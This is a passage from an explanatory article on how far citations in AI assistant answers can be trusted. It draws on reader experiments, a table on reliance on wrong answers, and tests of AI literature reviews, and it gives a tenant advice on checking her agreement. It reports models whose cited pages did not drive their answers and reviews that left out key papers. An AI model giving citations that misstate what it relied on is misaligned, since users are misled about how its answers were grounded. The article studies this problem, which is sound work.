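A worked example in *ProvenAI* (2026) has a similar mismatch. The model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited exactly the right pages. Removing one of the cited pages barely affected the output, but removing any one of seven uncited pages changed the answer or the citations.

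What the model relied on matters for the tenant's next question, though she may not care about it for this one, since a claim that clause 7 supports is grounded wherever the model found it. If the model took "one month" from memory and then found a clause to match, its answer gives her no reason to expect that it will pick up an unusual term elsewhere in the agreement. She could check which source it used by asking about a copy with an altered notice period, but not by inspecting the citation.

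### Who opens the sources?

Experiments on readers suggest that most citations go unopened. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations got random links taken from other people's questions.

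Readers trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though valid citations raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Readers hovered over a citation in just under 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976). Even the "valid" citations came from a web search that the researchers ran after the chatbot had answered, so they could not have been the source of what it wrote.

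People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations, so checking seems to have removed the unearned trust that random citations created. That comparison is based on a small number of answers.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants, but the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of each assistant's references. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5.

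The best evidence on whether sources help people reject wrong answers comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 308 people received difficult yes-or-no style questions with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
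|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct answer | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Confidence after a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Opened a source after a wrong answer | – | – | 28% | 22% |

Sources on their own cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points, yet people became more confident. With an explanation as well, which is how assistants usually present sources, people accepted wrong answers about as often as when they had neither. (Without any help, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

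When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source link answered correctly more often (37%) than people who had links but didn't open them (24%), though most of those who opened one still answered incorrectly. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. People opened sources about as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong.

Suppose the tenant opens one citation in ten, as Ding and colleagues' readers did, and recognises an unsupported claim 60% of the time when she looks, about the rate at which people find errors in spreadsheets. She would then catch 6 of every 100 unsupported claims. She would probably do better, because her home is at stake and the people in these experiments were answering questions for a few dollars. None of the experiments used the readers' own documents.

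### Would a warning help?

Some of Theta's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. When an explanation contradicted itself, agreement with the wrong answer fell from 83% to 70%.

Products could also highlight doubtful passages or add phrases such as "I'm not sure". Kim and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on both, in which some warnings helped people rely on models more appropriately and others didn't. Those warnings concerned the model's uncertainty, not whether a document supported the answer. A product could use an automatic checker to highlight unsupported sentences, but users might then assume that any sentence it didn't highlight was supported.

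### What no citation reveals

Users who check a citation start from a claim and go to the document, so they can catch something the model added but not something it left out. Suppose the tenant asks how much notice she must give, and the model replies "one month" and quotes the agreement exactly. She couldn't tell from that reply that the model had ignored the landlord's letter. A reply of "not in your files" is even harder to check because it has no citation to open.

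Al Kalbani and colleagues could count omissions because they knew which papers mattered. Of the 102 papers, 18 discussed the Spanish plume in depth. Codex's review left out 5 of these and NotebookLM's left out 2. Four of the five papers Codex omitted dated from 2020 or later, so a reader would have received a somewhat outdated account with references that looked sound. Claude Code included all 18, but it cited 79 papers in all, which doesn't show much judgment about which ones mattered. None of the reviews mentioned that Spain lies on the path of air travelling from Africa, a central point in the debate about where the plume comes from. One of the experts noticed this omission, but a reader would need to know the subject to do the same.

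Every summary leaves things out, so a reader can't treat each gap as an error. Asking for a table with one row for each document or clause makes gaps easier to see, because a missing clause number is easier to spot than a missing sentence in a paragraph. When Al Kalbani and colleagues asked for such a table, all three tools returned a row for each of the 102 papers, with no blank cells. But the rows can still be wrong. Of the papers that mentioned the plume only in passing, the tools classified between 40% and 79% as substantial discussions of it.

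### When checking is easy

The tenant is in a much better position than a scientist with 102 papers, because her agreement is a few pages long and she can search it for any phrase the model puts in quotation marks. If the search finds nothing, either the model has altered the wording or a line break has split the phrase, and a second search for two or three distinctive words will usually show which. If the phrase is there, she should read the whole clause, because a quotation can be exact and still mislead. For example, "The landlord may enter with 24 hours' notice" means something different if the next words are "except in an emergency".

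A user with a 2,000-word agreement may not need citations at all. She could read it in about eight minutes at 240 words a minute. Checking a 30-claim summary would take about 24 minutes at 47 seconds per check, the time one participant took in *Attribution Gradients*. Reading the agreement also reveals what the summary omits, which checking the summary's claims doesn't. If she reads it herself, the model is most useful for finding the right clause and explaining its wording.

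Some claims are hard to check even when the text is short. The tenant has to repeat the calculation to verify the last day for giving notice. She has to interpret the clause to verify that a ban on pets covers a visiting dog, which may be why she asked the model. And if she checks the end date of 1 August 2026, she will find it in the agreement exactly as quoted, even though that date is no longer in force.

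A large collection takes too long to read in full. The 300 documents that Hagar and colleagues used came to about 923,000 tokens, or roughly 48 hours of reading at the same speed. A journalist would have to check a sample of the claims. If one claim in a 30-claim answer is unsupported, a random check of ten has a one-in-three chance of including it. Errors came in groups in that test, with about three in each faulty response. With three unsupported claims among the 30, the chance of including at least one rises to 72%, and finding one is a good reason to check the other twenty.
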